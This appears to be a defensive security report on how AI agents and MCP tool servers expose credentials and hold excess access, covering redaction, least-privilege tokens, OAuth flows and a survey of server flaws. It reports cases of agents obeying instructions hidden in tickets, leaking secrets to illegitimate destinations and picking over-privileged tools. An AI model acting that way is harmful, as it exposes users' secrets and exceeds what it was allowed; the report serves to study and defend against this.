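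The software flagged 1,110 servers for printing or logging credentials, and 628 for printing or logging personal information. It found sensitive data flowing to a tool result or an outside request in at most 53. So although the paper emphasises data that slips into the model's context, it mostly measured plaintext secrets in local logs. What a tool server prints usually ends up in a terminal or log file, because the server returns its result to the host in a separate message. A skill's script can often return its result only by printing it, so any secrets it prints can reach the model's context.

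Some of the 53 may not be leaks in the usual sense. In one of the paper's examples, a server sends a search company's API key to that company in a request header, which is how the key works. The 12.4% is best read as the share of servers whose code could expose something private, often only with debug logging switched on. It is not comparable with the 3.1% for skills, which Chen and colleagues based on running the code.

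### Fixes, and what each leaves open

The easiest fix is to keep each secret in its own file. If the GitLab token in NordLayer's case had been in a separate file, reading that file ten times would have exposed one token instead of a collection of production passwords. The model provider would still have received the token, so it should have few permissions and expire soon. Separate files don't help if the agent prints the whole folder or, as in NordLayer's case, looks in the environment when a file is missing.

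For that second problem, the host should start each tool process with a clean environment that contains only the variables it needs. An agent that prints the environment then finds little of value. However, a tool can still print a credential it legitimately received, and it may be able to read login files in the user's home folder. A clean environment also would not have hidden the key that Xia and Park found, because that key was part of another program's command.

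Chen and colleagues recommend that hosts redact credentials from tool output before it enters the conversation. This is hard to do reliably. In Xia and Park's test on 200 synthetic sessions containing 852 fake credentials, replacing each recognised credential with a label such as "API key" still leaked 23.5% of the total. The leaked credentials were the 200 that appeared in pieces, which the rules did not recognise but a reader could reassemble.

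Redaction can also break the agent. In a separate test of 200 tasks, blanking out sensitive values cut the success rate to 2.5%, compared with 93.5% to 100% on the original text. That method also removed file paths, which agents need in order to act, so masking only credentials would probably lower the success rate less. Xia and Park's tool, SlotGuard, substitutes a fake value in the same format and restores the real one only when a local tool needs it. It leaked none of the 852 and kept task success between 89.5% and 100%. The results come from the tool's designers, who used synthetic data and say it cannot detect every secret or stop an injected instruction from sending data out.

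Logs need their own redaction because a secret can reach them without passing through the conversation. Kenney and colleagues advise removing authorization headers, cookies and signed URLs, while keeping the name of the connection, the decision to allow or refuse the call, and an identifier that links related entries. An investigator can then see which credential the agent used without seeing its value, which partly resolves the conflict between keeping complete logs and protecting secrets. Like the secret scanners, pattern-based redaction can miss passwords that people make up.

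The last fix is to keep secrets out of prompts, including the instruction files that many agents load at the start of each session. Radware's *The New .env* reports that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key through an agent file, the key appeared in no other project documentation. Radware sells security products, but the finding suggests that people write things for an agent that they would leave out of a public guide. Hosts can also block recognisable keys in chat messages. Neither measure affects what the agent later reads from a file or a tool.

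Telling the model to keep a secret is a weak safeguard. Okta's *Phishing the agent* describes tests in which some OpenClaw agents revealed secrets from their prompts or configuration files while others refused. *CredLeakBench* (2026) found that all seven models it tested sometimes gave credentials to illegitimate destinations. Restrictive instructions reduced these leaks, partly because they made the agents less willing to do anything. Explicitly checking the destination worked better because it could reduce leaks and also help agents finish legitimate tasks.

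Keeping credentials outside the agent would remove most of these paths, but this only works with tools that support it. Until a team has such tools, it should treat any credential that appears in a conversation as leaked and replace it, because nobody can reliably find every copy.

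## Why do agents hold more access than their tasks need?

If the support agent's GitHub token could only open issues in one repository and expired within an hour, a copy in an old log would be nearly useless to a thief. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its job requires. Few organisations achieve this, and the problem is older than agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed.

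### Where the excess comes from

Some services accept only a password or a broad key. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a study for the identity company Okta, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) found very few OAuth connections between security products and Microsoft's Copilot. They attributed this largely to the products, which offered few better ways to connect. GitHub's older tokens were also broad. DevClass explains that a developer with a demo project and a major production application in one account got a token that gave the same access to both. GitHub has since added fine-grained tokens, which developers can limit to chosen repositories, but the older "classic" tokens remain in use.

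Even where narrow tokens exist, choosing one is difficult because it is hard to predict what an agent will need to do. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a classic token that covers repositories. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools and one repository. But the next request may be to fix a failing build, which means changing code, and the one after that may concern another project. Anyone choosing a single permanent set of permissions will tend to cover every request they can think of.

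Convenience is another reason. According to nate (2026), in *Your Team Already Installed Shadow MCP*, a post on the blog of the API company Zuplo, developers create broad tokens because they work and narrowing them takes effort. Permissions also accumulate because, as Shen and colleagues point out, tool servers request more scopes as they gain features, and nobody removes those scopes when a feature disappears.

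Teams often connect agents through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This is sensible because, as Winterford and colleagues note, an API key created under an employee's account often disappears when the company deletes that account, which breaks whatever depended on the key. When several agents share one service account, though, the account needs every permission that any of them needs. If a billing agent must issue refunds and the support agent uses the same account, the support agent can issue refunds too, and the records show the same name for both. Shared keys are also hard to withdraw. As nate observes, if a key is pasted into ten editors, the company cannot cut off one copy without cutting off the rest.

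Agents on a developer's computer usually need no account of their own because they run under the developer's login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* warns that every MCP tool installed this way has the user's permissions, so each tool can read the credentials of all the others. Connecting to a remote tool server over OAuth avoids keeping credentials in a shared file but doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's access. On the remote servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, an agent could do whatever the user who authorised it could do. In June 2025, for example, administrators using Atlassian's server could not let agents edit wiki pages while barring them from changing tickets, though Atlassian may have added finer controls since.

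Finally, many tokens last indefinitely unless somebody sets an expiry date. According to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, classic tokens have no expiry requirement, and the default policy for organisations caps fine-grained tokens at 366 days. GitHub (2024) gave administrators a setting to cap either type at as little as one day. A new cap does not revoke existing tokens, but GitHub blocks those that exceed it from the organisation's resources. The setting is useful and takes minutes to change, but it may break some forgotten scripts.

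Agents may also use access they don't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Parkinson and colleagues gave each agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. They report that 6 of the 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of the 544 scenarios. The scenarios are synthetic, but the results suggest that agents can't be relied on to leave spare permissions unused.

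### What the surveys counted

Three security companies have measured how agents get their access. All three sell identity products, and each counted something different.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes a review by Astrix of open-source tool servers. Astrix downloaded the READMEs of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials that each one mentioned. It found that 88% of servers need credentials. About 53% of all servers use static API keys or access tokens, which stay the same until somebody replaces them, and 8.5% use OAuth. Another 26.4% need credentials whose type the model could not determine. Among servers whose credential type the model could identify, about 86% use static credentials.

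About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real tool server, so the percentages probably describe between 3,600 and 3,800 servers, fewer than the headline figure. Astrix also favoured repositories with many stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), so the sample is not random. Nobody checked the code, and Skverer concedes that the model probably made errors in judging whether a server needs credentials at all. The gap between static keys and OAuth is wide enough to remain even if there were many errors. But the study did not measure how much access each key grants, so a GitHub token limited to one repository for one week would still count as static.

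Hush Security's September 2026 survey comes closer to measuring excess access. It examined about 82,000 configuration files for coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. In 12% of the places where a file supplies a credential, the credential appeared in plain text. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a defined expiry policy, 80% never expire by default.

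These percentages are calculated from different totals, which Help Net Security does not give. Hush did not try any of the credentials, so it must have inferred their scope and expiry from their type, and developers may have narrowed some keys that it counted as broad. The most reliable figure is probably the 24% of all hard-coded credentials that were of types that are both broad and non-expiring by design. That figure may be too low, because 55% of the hard-coded secrets had no format that identifies a vendor, which makes their scope hard to judge. All the files were public, and developers who publish their configuration may also be less careful than average about permissions.

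Winterford and colleagues compared the ways of authorising an agent, using the published plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot as their sample.

| | Username and password | API key | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plugins | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| What Copilot sends with each request | The password of a service account | A long-lived key | A short-lived token |
| Limits on access | Whatever the account can do | Administrators are more likely to restrict it | Administrators set scopes for the application |
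| Expiry | None unless somebody changes the password | Often available as a setting | Automatic |
| If the company deletes the account behind it | The connection breaks | The connection often breaks | The connection keeps working |

An account that signs in with only a password also cannot use multifactor authentication, which asks for further proof such as a code from a phone, whereas an account that created an API key can. The ranking is sound, although Winterford and colleagues don't say how many plugins they examined. As on Maya's route, OAuth still leaves a stored client secret, here on Microsoft's servers.

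The same study compared two ways to connect an agent to Atlassian. A server built by volunteers accepts passwords, personal tokens and OAuth, and if its settings file contains more than one, it gives the password top priority and OAuth the lowest. A user who sets up OAuth but leaves an old password in the file therefore gets the weakest option. Atlassian's own server accepts only OAuth. The server from Auth0, an Okta product, starts with no scopes selected and makes the administrator choose them, which is a better default than selecting every scope and relying on the administrator to remove the unnecessary ones.

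### Narrowing a token along five dimensions

A token can be too broad in several ways at once. The table gives a broad and a narrow choice for each limit on the support agent's tokens.

| Limit | Broad choice | Narrow choice |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read, write and delete | Create issues and propose changes |
| Resource | All the company's repositories | The repository of the billing software |
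| Audience | Any service that trusts the company's identity provider | One tool server |
| Lifetime | A year | An hour |
| User | The shared automation account | The agent, acting for Maya |

GitHub supports most of the narrow access options. A company can register its agent as a GitHub App, a program with its own identity and permissions. As Parkinson and colleagues note, the app can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Those tokens identify the app, so the company needs a separate record that Maya made the request.

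OAuth handles the dimensions through separate standards. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists resource indicators, which tie a token to one audience; token exchange, which can record who acts for whom; and Rich Authorization Requests, which add structured detail. An ordinary scope permits a kind of action without limiting its content. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make transfers but cannot restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. A Rich Authorization Request can specify the amount and recipient, but then each transfer needs its own authorisation, which in practice means asking the user every time.

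For some tasks, there is no single narrowest permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that allow each operation. To read the details of a BigQuery database project, a program can use either of two Google permissions. One covers 286 operations across 10 services and allows changes to BigQuery data. The other covers 565 operations across 27 services but is read-only. A company worried about tampering should choose the read-only one, while a company worried about leaks might prefer the one that covers less.

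Xu found this kind of conflict in about 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, but in only 3.2% of comparable Google tasks. He generated the tasks from the tables, so real workloads may differ. Microsoft's privilege levels don't help much with these choices. For one task, two permissions share the highest level, 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that each perform an operation) and the other reaches 11. An administrator should check what a permission covers instead of relying on its level.

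### Acting as a user and acting for a user

The fifth dimension, the user, needs the most machinery. On the way to the database, the agent program exchanged Maya's token for a new one. The standard by Jones and colleagues defines such an exchange as follows.

1. The agent program sends Maya's token to the identity provider as the "subject token", which identifies the person it works for. It adds its own token as the "actor token". It also names the service where it will use the result, the database tool server, and the scope it wants, such as reading payments. As before, it must also prove its own identity.

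2. The identity provider validates both tokens and applies its policy. Maya's token may contain an entry called "may_act", which names a program that may act for her, and the provider can use it to refuse any other program.

3. The provider issues a new token. Maya is still its subject, and an entry called "act" names the agent. The provider can allow less than the agent requested, but its response must then state the scope that it granted.

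4. The tool server validates the new token as usual and decides what to allow based on Maya, the agent and the scope.

Without the actor token in the first step, the result can only be impersonation, in which the agent acts as Maya. Suppose Maya may look up customers and issue refunds, while company policy lets the agent look up customers and file bugs. An agent that acts as Maya can issue refunds, because the tool server receives only her identity. If the agent acts for Maya, the tool server receives both identities and can allow only what both may do, which here is looking up customers. Someone still has to write that rule, because the standard provides both identities but does not require the service to limit access to the permissions they share.

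The identity provider's settings need checking, because the actor token is optional and the provider decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. A team can check by opening one of its own exchanged tokens and looking for the "act" entry. The gap in the standards that McGuinness describes also includes the lack of a standard way to identify the kind of actor, so a service that wants stricter rules for AI agents than for ordinary programs has to keep its own list of agents.

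An agent can also request too much access without anyone noticing. Jones and colleagues explain that a token requested for several services and several scopes covers every combination of them. If an agent needs only to read from a database and write to an issue tracker, but requests both scopes for both services at once, it has asked for four permissions, including writing to the database. Two separate requests avoid this.

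An agent may also pass work to another agent, which exchanges the token again. The new token's "act" entry names the second agent and keeps the first nested inside it as a record. The standard forbids services from using the nested names in access decisions, so if the first agent had stricter limits than the second, the identity provider has to carry those limits over into the new token's scope.

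### Repository-hours

Limiting which resources a token opens and how long it lasts can greatly reduce an agent's access. Suppose Maya's company has 200 repositories, and the support agent's GitHub token opens all of them for a year. Roughly measured, that is 200 × 365 × 24, or 1,752,000 repository-hours of access, compared with one repository-hour for a one-hour token that opens a single repository.

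That comparison overstates the short token's advantage over a year, because the agent needs a new token every hour. If it works eight hours a day for 250 days, it uses 2,000 such tokens a year, for a total of 2,000 repository-hours. The broad token still provides 876 times as much access. If the agent ran day and night, the total would be 8,760 repository-hours, and the remaining factor of 200 would come entirely from limiting the repositories. The comparison of 1,752,000 with one still applies to a single stolen copy, which a thief can use only until it expires or somebody revokes it.

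Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar measure, authority-time, which is weighted by what the agent can do. In their example weights, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9. On that scale, a year of write access to 200 repositories comes to 5,256,000. They acknowledge that the weights are arbitrary, but the weights correct one fault of plain repository-hours, which count reading a file the same as deleting a project.

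Repository-hours also don't account for how sensitive each repository is or how quickly a thief can act. An hour of access to the payment software could be worse than a year of access to the code for the company's public website. Someone with a token for all 200 repositories might copy everything in an afternoon, so cutting the token's lifetime from a year to a day divides the figure by 365 but may protect very little of the code. Limiting the repositories protects better against a thief who uses the token immediately. Short lifetimes help most with copies that sit in logs, backups and commit history until somebody finds them. GitGuardian's retests showed how long such copies can stay usable.

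The measure also leaves out the credential that obtains the tokens. A GitHub App uses a private key to request tokens, and the key works for every repository where the company has installed the app. If the support agent's program holds that key, a thief who takes it can request new tokens indefinitely, so the one-hour limit gives little protection. The company should keep the key away from the agent and install the app only on the repositories it needs. When a secrets vault issues short-lived credentials, the credential used to log in to the vault needs the same care.

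### Do narrow tokens stop agents from finishing their work?

Developers reasonably complain that a token covering only the expected steps of a task will fail at an unexpected one, when agents are useful because they can work out the steps for themselves. If the support agent traces the double payment to a second repository, it cannot continue with its one-repository token, perhaps late in the evening when nobody is there to help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a least-privilege system should be judged on wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as on the attacks it blocks. Few of the proposed systems have numbers for all of these.

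The complaint holds for a single narrow token that never changes, but it is weaker against tokens that change with the work. The simplest version is the step-up request, which the MCP guidance recommends. The agent starts with little access and asks for more when it reaches a step that needs it. Xu tested whether asking step by step leads to more access than planning the whole job in advance. In 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 workflows built from Google's tables, both approaches ended with the same minimal permissions. This suggests that asking late rarely leads to extra access, at least with Google's permissions. It doesn't show that agents complete the work, because no agent carried out the workflows.

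An agent also has to request the right permission. When Xu had six leading models choose among permissions that were each sufficient for the task, they avoided needlessly large ones in 99% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1% of decisions, however, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of his risk measures (operations, writes, services reached and administrative powers). The software that grants the permission should therefore choose it or show a person the alternatives.

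Parkinson and colleagues propose limiting step-up requests. Extra access would be a lease that expires automatically, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each lease draws on a budget, and repeated requests use up more of it. In their worked example, an agent fixing a failing build reads the code first, requests write access only after finding the fault, and gives up that access after six minutes. An agent that requested everything at the start would have held write access for 20 minutes. They also simulate an agent that follows a hostile instruction to collect private code. It obtains eight private repositories before the budget runs out, but a fixed rule stops it from publishing anything after it has read both untrusted text and private data.

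These results come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested the system with real agents. The fixed rule would also block legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception. Parkinson and colleagues say that the budget limits how much an agent can reach, but a leak can happen in seconds.

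Another approach is to work out the permissions when somebody assigns the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and grant only the access it calls for. This works well for "file a bug about this payment" but less well for "find out why customers are leaving", which doesn't name the systems involved. A hostile instruction added to the task text could also widen the permissions.

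The company can also use separate identities for reading and writing. Maya's agent would investigate with a read-only identity, and a small separate program would file the bug with an identity that can only create issues in one repository. Most of the unexpected steps in an investigation involve reading, so the agent can still explore freely without being able to change much. This doesn't help much if the same agent holds both credentials, because an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket can then make it misuse either one. It works best if the writing program accepts only a few fixed fields, such as a title and a customer number, and never reads the ticket. Even then, the read-only identity shouldn't cover everything, because the agent could leak anything it can read.

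Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on the 544 benchmark scenarios with the privilege level added to each tool's description. This cut needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format made no such difference. With an added instruction to prefer the weaker tool, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. These changes are easy to make, but almost half of the scenarios still had no safe result, so the token must also limit the agent's access.

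Rare and irreversible actions, such as deleting a repository or refunding a large sum, can wait for a person's approval. This safeguard works only if the person doesn't see such requests all day. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were no doubt correct, but a person who says yes that often is unlikely to read each request closely. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), MCP requires hosts to get the user's consent before a tool runs but cannot enforce this. MCP also has no way to tie consent to particular details, such as one refund for one customer, or to withdraw it later.

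The host therefore has to provide these controls itself. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the approval message from facts the system holds, such as the task, the access requested and what the session has already read, because the agent's explanation may come from the same hostile text that prompted the request. They also suggest combining related requests. In their simulated attack, the owner receives one question about 22 private repositories during what should have been a summary of public issues. This is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate questions.

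## What goes wrong when tool servers rely on OAuth?

OAuth tokens can expire, carry narrow scopes and identify a user, so connecting an agent through OAuth avoids several problems of static keys. But the login involves several programs, often from different organisations, and each must make the right checks. If one skips a check, an outsider may obtain a valid token without finding a credential in any file or log.

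### The login, step by step

Suppose Maya's company gives her an agent that runs on her laptop, and replaces its local GitHub tool server with a remote one that another firm runs. The client is the part of the agent program that talks to the tool server. An authorization server issues tokens for the tool server. The tool server also has to log in to GitHub, the upstream service. The process below follows the current Model Context Protocol rules and includes the extra GitHub login that many tool servers need.

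1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and points to a page that names its authorization server. The client reads that server's published settings and records its issuer, which is its official name.

2. The client needs an ID that the authorization server accepts. It also declares a redirect address, the place to which the browser will carry the result of the login. For a program on a laptop this is usually a "localhost" address, which means the same computer.

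3. The client makes up a long random value, the verifier, and computes a fingerprint of it, the challenge. It then opens Maya's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the challenge, the client's ID and redirect address, the address of the tool server, and another random value called the state.

4. The authorization server compares the redirect address with the one on record for that ID. It logs Maya in and shows a consent page, which should name the client and the address that will receive the result. Maya presses "allow".

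5. The tool server sends Maya's browser on to GitHub, where the firm registered it long ago under a fixed ID. Maya approves there too. GitHub returns a code, and the tool server trades it for a GitHub token.

6. The authorization server sends the browser to the client's redirect address with a code of its own, which should work only once. The client checks that the state matches the value it sent. If the response names an issuer, the client also compares that with the one it recorded.

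7. The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server. The server computes the verifier's fingerprint, compares it with the challenge and issues an access token whose audience is the tool server.

8. The client calls the tool server with this token. The tool server checks it, then uses its own GitHub token to file the bug.

The verifier and challenge together are called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). A program that people install on their own computers cannot keep a password secret, because everyone who installs it has a copy. With PKCE, someone who intercepts the code on its way back cannot use it without the verifier. PKCE protects only logins that the user's own client began. An attacker who writes the login link also chooses the verifier, so the redirect check and the consent page have to provide the protection.

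An agent may use a dozen tool servers, each with its own authorization server. Without the issuer check, a malicious authorization server could trick the client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. For now, the rules let the client continue without the check if the authorization server neither sends its name nor advertises that it does.

### Clients that nobody has registered

In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with a service once, by hand. That doesn't suit MCP, where any client may need to connect to a tool server it has never used before. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways for a client to get its ID.

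With pre-registration, someone registers the client in advance and gives it an ID. Under the rules, clients should use a pre-registered ID if they have one. Pre-registration is the obvious choice for a company that knows which agents its staff use.

With a client ID metadata document, the client's maker publishes a file on its website that lists the client's name and redirect addresses, and the file's URL serves as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file and rejects any redirect address that isn't in it, so an attacker who uses the client's ID cannot add a web address without controlling the maker's site.

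With dynamic client registration, the client sends its name and redirect address to an open endpoint and immediately receives an ID, with no person involved. Anyone on the internet can register a client this way, under any name.

Metadata documents are better, but they prove only who controls a website, and an attacker can publish one too. They also don't protect localhost addresses. According to the November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification, a hostile program on the user's computer can present the real client's ID and wait on a localhost address for the authorization code. The consent page would then show the real client's name.

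### How the rules changed

A tool server that followed MCP's authentication rules when it was built may break them now. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists five versions of the rules as of mid-November 2026.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework. Developers chose their own method or none. |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for all clients. Dynamic registration recommended. |
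| June 2025 | The tool server's role is to check tokens. It must say which authorization server it uses and verify that each token was issued for it. Clients must name the tool server when they request a token. |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents recommended. Dynamic registration becomes optional. |
| July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated. Clients must check the issuer when a response names one, and must not reuse an ID or password from one authorization server at another. |

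In the latest version, from July 2026, dynamic registration still works but will be removed in a future version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal, so removal should not happen before July 2027. Dhamsania's advice to check the issuer "ahead of it becoming mandatory" is slightly out of date, because clients already have to check it. The expected change is that authorization servers will have to send the issuer.

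Authorization has remained optional throughout, so a tool server that lets in everybody does not violate the rules.

### Finding 7,973 live tool servers

The best evidence on what operators do comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Fudan University. The team searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for text and headers typical of MCP, and found 28,715 unique combinations of network address and port. A script sent each one the opening message of an MCP conversation, and 7,973 answered in the correct format. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

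Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a login. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key.

The 40.55% is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers the researchers checked, a random sample of unstated size, were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

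The count treats each combination of network address and port as a separate server, so it counts one service running on several machines several times. Among the servers that the team examined more closely, over a third were such duplicates or overlaps. The search engines also miss servers behind firewalls, where companies keep many of their internal tools. A repeat of the survey will need a different probe, because the July 2026 version removes the opening message that the script relied on.

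Astrix found OAuth on only 8.5% of tool servers, compared with 30% in the study by Zhou and colleagues, mainly because Astrix read the documentation of open-source projects while Zhou and colleagues contacted running servers over the internet. Many open-source tool servers run on the user's own machine, where the MCP rules advise against OAuth. Astrix also counted any credential a server needs, including keys for the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues looked at how clients authenticate to the server. A GitHub tool server that logs users in through OAuth and then calls GitHub with a static key could therefore count as OAuth in one study and as a static key in the other. The 30% figure is better for remote servers, and the 8.5% figure is better for open-source code.

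### From 7,973 servers to 119

To look for flaws in the OAuth logins, Zhou and colleagues needed servers that their own client could join without anyone's help. That meant servers with dynamic registration, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers (46%) advertised. They then removed:

- 387 duplicates;
- 32 that turned out not to require a login;
- 7 that answered a login request without waiting for any user to act;
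- 573 that they could not test, of which 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 advertised a registration endpoint that did not exist.

This left 119. Some exclusions may have hidden serious problems, since a login that finishes before the user does anything looks like a flaw in itself. Others, especially the 316 with company controls, probably removed some of the more careful operators.

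The researchers connected to each of the 119 tool servers with Microsoft's Copilot in the VS Code editor and recorded the traffic. Their software grouped the messages into complete logins and separated the client's login to the tool server from the server's login to the upstream service. It looked for missing protections, then sent altered requests to see whether the server would refuse them. The researchers checked its 379 alerts by hand, confirming 325 and rejecting 54. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone's data.

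### Nine flaws and how common they are

Zhou and colleagues sorted the flaws into nine types in four categories. Three categories follow from how MCP uses OAuth, and the fourth covers mistakes that occur in OAuth deployments generally.

| Category | Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers, of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Malicious registration | The server registers any redirect address a stranger submits | 114 (95.8%) |
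| Dynamic registration | Blind trust in clients | The server accepts an ID that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Delegated authorization | Inconsistent layers | The client's login uses PKCE, but the upstream login does not | 12 (10.1%) |
| Delegated authorization | Altered return address | An outsider can change a return address that the server stores inside the upstream state value | 7 (5.9%) |
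| Open client environment | PKCE downgrade | The server accepts logins without PKCE, or with a weak form that sends the verifier itself as the challenge | 81 (68.1%) |
| Open client environment | Consent page bypass | The consent page does not show the redirect address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Open redirect | The server accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
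| Common OAuth mistakes | Weak state | The state is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Code replay | A code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) |

Every server had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more categories. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, but the counts for the nine types add up to 335. They don't explain the gap, which is too small to change the order of the common flaws.

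The finding that every server was flawed rests largely on malicious registration, and it is debatable how serious that is on its own. Open registration lets unknown clients join, and the server can't know in advance every honest web address that website-based clients will need for their redirects. An attacker who registers a malicious address still has to persuade Maya to follow a link, log in and approve. She might notice an unfamiliar address on the consent page, but 72 of the servers don't show one. Since 114 servers accept any address, at least 67 must both accept any address and hide it, which is the most worrying result in the study. On those servers, Maya has little to judge by except a client name that the attacker chose.

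Zhou and colleagues write that enforcing PKCE would neutralise the most prevalent flaw, but malicious registration is more prevalent, and PKCE doesn't stop an attacker who began the login. Enforcing PKCE is still worthwhile because it protects against intercepted codes. The paper also cites an earlier study of ordinary OAuth providers, in which a PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE, and 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. So tool servers look worse than other OAuth services on PKCE, though poor OAuth settings are common in both groups.

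The delegated flaws are rarer partly because only 81 of the 119 servers had an upstream login. Among those, 18 (22%) had at least one delegated flaw.

These percentages describe the 119 selected servers, not all 7,973. The 119 are 1.5% of the total and about 5% of those with OAuth, and the researchers picked them because they let clients register themselves. A server whose administrator registers each client by hand cannot have the malicious registration flaw. The paper reports that all 1,118 OAuth servers offer dynamic registration, but this is true only because servers without it were left out of that group.

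The team reported the flaws to the operators and obtained nine CVE identifiers (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Seven concern malicious registration, including one for a server that gives coding agents access to error-monitoring data. The other two appear to cover the open customer database and a server for managing documents and projects. The document server accepted altered redirect addresses and didn't require PKCE, so an attacker could have taken over the account of a user who approved a forged login link.

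### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with special rights that someone without those rights tricks into using them on their behalf. A support agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket is one example. A tool server is also at risk because it has access to GitHub or a database and acts on requests from many clients. Three mistakes can make it a confused deputy, and each needs a different check.

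The simplest mistake is to skip audience validation, which checks that a token was issued for the server receiving it. Suppose Maya also connects her agent to a travel-booking tool server that logs people in through her company's identity provider and receives a token proving she is Maya. A dishonest employee at the booking service could send that token to the tool server for the customer database. If the database server checks only that the token is genuine and belongs to Maya, it will use its own database login to look up customers for the employee. Audience validation prevents this because the token names the travel service, so the database server must refuse it.

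The check works only if the token names a specific audience. MCP clients must state which tool server they want a token for, even if the authorization server ignores this. If it does, every token may carry the same general audience, and the tool server can't tell whether a token was meant for it. The authorization server therefore needs to issue tokens for specific tool servers, and each tool server needs to check them.

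Some tool servers accept whatever token the client sends and pass it unchanged to the service behind them, which saves the developer from arranging a separate login. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this "token passthrough" and forbids it. The upstream service may trust the token because it arrives through the tool server, or skip its own check because the tool server is supposed to have done one. Its logs may then attribute the request to the wrong program, and somebody with a stolen token can use the tool server as a relay. To prevent this, the tool server should accept only tokens meant for it and obtain a separate one for each upstream service, either through a login like the one at GitHub or through token exchange, as on Maya's route to the database. The upstream service should check the token's audience too.

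The third mistake concerns consent, and an audience check does not help with it. According to the MCP guidance, the problem arises only when the upstream service remembers earlier approvals and the tool server uses one fixed ID there, lets clients register themselves, and does not ask for consent separately for each client.

Suppose Maya approved the tool server at GitHub last month, and GitHub recorded her approval in her browser. An attacker now registers their own client with the tool server and sends Maya a login link. When she opens it, GitHub skips the consent prompt because it recognises the tool server's fixed client ID. The tool server completes the login and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's redirect address. The resulting token is genuine and has the correct audience, but Maya never agreed to give the attacker's client access.

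The tool server prevents this by showing its own consent page for every new client before it contacts GitHub, and by storing approvals for each pair of user and client. If the server sets the browser cookie that tracks the login before Maya has approved, an attacker can send her past the consent page. A server needs these protections for as long as it keeps dynamic registration for older clients.

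The altered return address in the table is a related failure. Zhou and colleagues describe a server for managing database projects that stored the address where it would send the final code in the state value, which travels through the user's browser. The server did not check whether the state value had been changed when it came back, so after a genuine login it would have sent the code to the altered address. Keeping the address on the server and putting only a random reference in the state value fixes this.

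Tool servers face a similar risk with stored work. MCP has had no sessions since July 2026, so a server that stores data between requests, such as a half-finished order, gives the client a reference number for that data. The server must check that the number belongs to the user who presents it. Otherwise anyone who obtains or guesses the number can continue someone else's work.

### Settings for each party

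Most of these flaws come down to a few settings, but they belong to different people.

| Who | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server operator | Refuse every token that names another audience | Reuse of tokens from other services |
| Tool server operator | Obtain a separate token for each upstream service | Token forwarding |
| Tool server operator | Ask for consent for each new client before the upstream login | Access through an old approval |
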